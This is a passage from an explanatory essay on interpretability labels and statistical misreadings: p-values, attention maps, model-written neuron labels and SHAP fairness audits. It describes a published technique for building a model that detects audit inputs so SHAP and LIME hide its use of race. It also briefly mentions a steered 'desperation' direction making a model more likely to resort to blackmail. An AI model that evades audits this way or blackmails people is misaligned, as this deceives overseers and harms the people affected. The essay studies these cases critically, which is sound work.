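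The other explanation is that the everyday concept combines several things. In people, recognising danger, feeling afraid and preparing to run usually happen together, so the word "fear" covers them all. A language model may have some of these without the others. The brain-imaging evidence that Goldenberg and Gross use against the vectors also supports this view, because if human fear has no uniform signature, lacking one doesn't rule out fear in a model. Beliefs may be similar. People contradict themselves too, and a model could represent truth separately for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of them.

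I think the burden of proof should be on whoever offers the second explanation, because it can be used to defend any label against any result. They should have to name the parts of the concept and say what each part predicts. Suppose someone responds to the maze experiment by saying that valence includes surprise, so that an unexpected gain is better than an expected one. If the direction measured only surprise, an announced outcome should hardly affect it on arrival, since the model already has that information. In Qwen3-4B, announced outcomes were easier to tell apart than unannounced ones, whichever kind the researchers had used to fit the direction. So this direction can't mainly measure surprise, and anyone who still calls it valence needs a different explanation of why the announcement matters.

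## How statistics are misread and what a report should state

A direction labelled "valence" is easy to misread because nobody has settled what it measures. But people also misread p-values and confidence intervals, even though both have had exact definitions for decades.

### P-values and confidence intervals

In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a statement on p-values, its first on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar recall that the experts who drafted it found points of intense disagreement as easily as points of agreement. They settled on six principles:

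1. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model.
2. It is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Researchers should disclose every analysis they ran, not just the ones that worked.
5. A p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect.
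6. By itself, a p-value isn't a good measure of the evidence for or against a hypothesis.

People often misread a p-value as the probability that there is no effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, 100 of them right. At a threshold of 0.05, about 45 of the 900 wrong ideas will give significant results. If the tests detect 80% of real effects, about 80 of the right ideas will too. So about 45 of the 125 significant results are false, which is 36%, not 5%.

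A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology which of six statements followed from a hypothetical professor's report of an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. None of them followed, and someone guessing at random would accept three on average. The researchers accepted an average of 3.45, and first-year students, who had never studied statistical inference, accepted 3.51.

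*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of this kind, with more than 15,000 participants. In one of them, 80% of methodology instructors, 90% of research psychologists and every psychology student accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result.

Figures like these sound worse than they are. If people got each of six statements wrong 40% of the time, independently, 95% of them would make at least one mistake. Some of the statements are also debatable. One expresses 95% confidence that the reported interval contains the mean, which is close to what many textbooks say, and critics of Hoekstra's survey argued that people may have understood such statements in a correct sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues reply in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*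 (2015) that the correct senses only restate the definition of the procedure and imply nothing about where the mean lies. Other statements have no correct interpretation. In a 1986 survey of 70 academic psychologists, 60% agreed that a p-value of 0.01 meant that 99% of repeat experiments would be significant.

The format of a result has some effect on how people interpret it. Lytsy and colleagues describe research on Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. In another study, published researchers compared two similar results shown as intervals. The similarity was recognised by 95% of those who didn't mention significance, but by only 40% of those who did. The researchers chose how to read the intervals, so the gap may partly reflect their training. Some statisticians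 would also replace the terms "confidence" and "significance" with "compatibility" and "surprise".

### When a name suggests a meaning

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which he said misled other people and the programmers themselves about what the programs did. He called such names *wishful mnemonics*. He suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He also thought the General Problem Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

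*Attention* became a similar case. Attention combines information from different words by taking a weighted average,

$$\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Researchers often displayed the weights as a coloured map over the text, and it was natural to assume that the model had relied most on the darkest words.

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this assumption on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. This can happen when words have similar vectors, because moving weight from one to another barely changes the average. In a recurrent network, each word's vector contains information from its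 neighbours, so many of the vectors may be similar.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one input at a time without changing the rest of the network, so possibly no trained model would produce those weights. They also tried replacing the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets accuracy hardly fell, so the weights couldn't explain much there. On others, the learned weights were useful even to a simpler network, which is evidence that they carry information about the words. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation". The comparison with equal weights is useful under any definition, because it can show that a coloured map of the weights isn't worth interpreting.

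Bordt and colleagues suspect that the word "explanation" has caused confusion because it invites comparison with the explanations people give. Experienced users can also misread labels. In a small study of a plotting tool, *FINCH* (2025), one experienced machine-learning user took "uncertainty" to mean the model's uncertainty about its prediction, which wasn't what the plot showed.

### Labels written by a model

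Language models now write many of the labels in interpretability research. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each of the more than 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Jing Huang and colleagues then checked these descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied.

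The choice of text is one source of error. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. The sentences from one dataset often followed a clear pattern, but those from another dataset followed a different one. Someone who used only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron a label that was too narrow.

To catch this error, a researcher can write the label using one source of text and test it on another. The test should include sentences that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, because a label based only on the strongest examples may miss most of what the neuron responds to. If the label is meant to describe how the neuron affects the model's output, the researcher also has to change the neuron's activity and check how the output changes.

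### Zero taken as "no effect"

In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used the health records of 61,094 patients to imitate past trials of lung cancer drugs. They wanted to know which eligibility rules excluded patients unnecessarily. They measured treatment effect with the *hazard ratio*, the death rate of treated patients divided by that of the control group, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. A rule's Shapley value was the average change in this ratio from adding the rule to different combinations of the others. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this study as an example of reading values near zero as "no effect".

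Here is an invented case with two rules:

| Rules in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding rule A lowers the ratio by 0.05 if B is absent and raises it by 0.05 if B is present. The average is zero, and the same is true of B. Yet a trial that uses both rules could get a ratio of 0.75 by dropping either one. (The impossibility theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it is about features that can take many values and a rule is either in force or not. The averaging is enough to cause the problem.)

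Liu and colleagues also loosened the restrictive rules and recalculated. On average, the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. This more direct evidence supports their advice to broaden the criteria, but it doesn't establish that any particular rule had no effect.

A later review, *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, reports that the hazard ratios increased by "a mere 0.05". They fell by that amount, so the review presents a small benefit as a small harm. A reader could have caught the mistake if the number had come with an explanation, such as "the ratio fell by 0.05, which favours the treatment".

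### Zero taken as fairness

To check whether a model discriminates, auditors sometimes look at the attribution score of a protected feature such as race. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to defeat this check. SHAP and LIME compute attribution scores by running the model mostly on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack's team built a model that recognised these artificial inputs and used a harmless feature to classify them, while using race to make decisions about real people. As a result, SHAP and LIME mostly attributed the model's decisions to the harmless feature.

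A developer who wants to hide something may not need to build such a model. Jessica Hullman, summarising a 2023 talk by von Luxburg, notes that attribution methods give such different results that a company can easily choose one that hides important information.

A SHAP score of zero can mislead readers even when nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant from one district and rejects all others. The district is home to 80% of applicants from one ethnic group and 30% from another. The model never receives an applicant's ethnicity, so the interventional SHAP score for ethnicity is exactly zero. But the model approves 80% of applicants from the first group and only 30% from the second.

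Anyone who has the decisions and the group memberships can calculate this gap of 50 percentage points directly. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of measure over attribution scores. The auditor still has to choose a fairness measure. One compares approval rates, and another compares how often the lender rejects people who would have repaid. When groups repay at different rates, a model usually can't equalise every such measure, so the auditor should state which one they used.

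The same advice applies to robustness. To find out whether small changes to an image can flip its label, we should search for such changes and count the images whose labels flip. The search may miss some, so the count is a lower limit on how many images are vulnerable.

### When a picture ends the inquiry

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP and additive models. They interviewed six people about problems that come up in their work, then planted similar problems in census data on income. For example, they changed the ages of some high earners to 38, the average age, so the model learned a false association between being 38 and earning more. They watched 11 data scientists explore the results, then surveyed 197 more. Participants often trusted the tools too much and rationalized suspicious plots. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

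Later studies have looked at why people stop asking questions. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw everything, including charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

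| | Other two groups | Group that saw everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% | 89.3% |

In the basic group, 12 of 28 people raised a concern about race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out the rule. But the sample was small, and answers differed significantly between groups on only one of the four questions about fairness and ethics, the one about race.

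One of the model's accuracy figures was 93.7%, but a model that passed every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time. Participants didn't see that comparison, or the share of each group that the model failed.

Explanations can also help people notice a problem. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested SHAP, LIME and three other tools on biased models. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they had noticed its bias. This is a correlation, and people who were already suspicious may have studied the charts more carefully. Still, it is plausible that charts reduce trust when they reveal bias and raise it when they only look thorough.

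In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations raised analysts' confidence but not their accuracy. The effect was clearest for three versions of SHAP, each of which raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Confidence was also a poor indicator of mistakes. For each unit of error in the model's score, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, while the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%.

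Some people do question statistical explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law. Participants called a SHAP plot "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought such plots might mislead. One participant thought customers could use even an explanation they didn't understand to contest a decision.

### When intuitive labels are safe

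Good descriptive labels are still useful, because they make it easier to think of experiments. Someone who hears that a direction represents "desperation" can ask whether it responds to a tight deadline, or whether subtracting it makes a model cheat less. An arbitrary name like G0034 would suggest neither experiment. Descriptive labels also help researchers in different laboratories notice that they are studying the same thing. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses, not to test them.

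A report can safely label a statistic with an intuitive concept if it explains how to compute the statistic and states what result would make the label's proposer abandon the label. The proposer should also test the label against a rival. For example, "task going badly" was a rival label for "desperation".

McDermott's substitution is a useful test of the conclusion. The claim "Adding direction 37, which we derived from stories about desperate characters, made the model more likely to resort to blackmail" is as well supported as it was under the original name. But "The model resorted to blackmail because of direction 37" no longer sounds like an explanation, and it clearly still needs evidence of how much the model's ordinary behaviour depends on that direction.

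### What a report should state

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers specify what they are explaining, quantify their uncertainty, compare the result with null models, and list the alternatives that remain. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them instead of picking one. Researchers don't have to use the paper's notation, but they should be able to provide this information if asked.

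Suppose a researcher trains linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using a language model's activations. The model has 12 layers. The researcher chooses the best layer using one set of reviews, then tests the probe once on 500 new ones and gets 84% right. With these invented figures, the report could state:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did training make sentiment easier to read from the model's activations? |
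| Estimand | Expected accuracy of the chosen probe on new reviews from the same website, minus the average for copies of the model with random weights |
| Assumptions | The test reviews are a random sample from that website, and star ratings correctly label their sentiment |
| Uncertainty | 84% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 87%; the interval doesn't cover retraining the language model |
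| Comparison | The whole procedure, including the choice of layer, repeated on 100 random copies; they averaged 77%, and three reached 84% or more, so $p=4/101\approx0.04$ |
| Readings not ruled out | The probe detects words like "awful" and not the reviewer's overall opinion; the model doesn't use this information; the probe fails on other kinds of text |

The main result is then a gain of about 7 percentage points over random networks, rather than 34 points over guessing. The researcher can claim some evidence that training made sentiment easier to read from the activations. Claiming that the model knows how the reviewer feels would require more experiments. Testing the probe on reviews like "not awful at all" would help show whether it responds to individual words or to the reviewer's opinion, and removing the probe's direction from the activations would test whether the model uses it.

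The extra work needn't be large. *Dead Salmons* notes that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and that several kinds of null model need only a single run of the network or less. But the law-exam study suggests that adding six careful entries to a report could reassure readers in the same way as irrelevant charts, especially if the headline still gives only the 84%. The report should therefore give the comparison with random networks and the most serious remaining alternative in the same sentence as the result.
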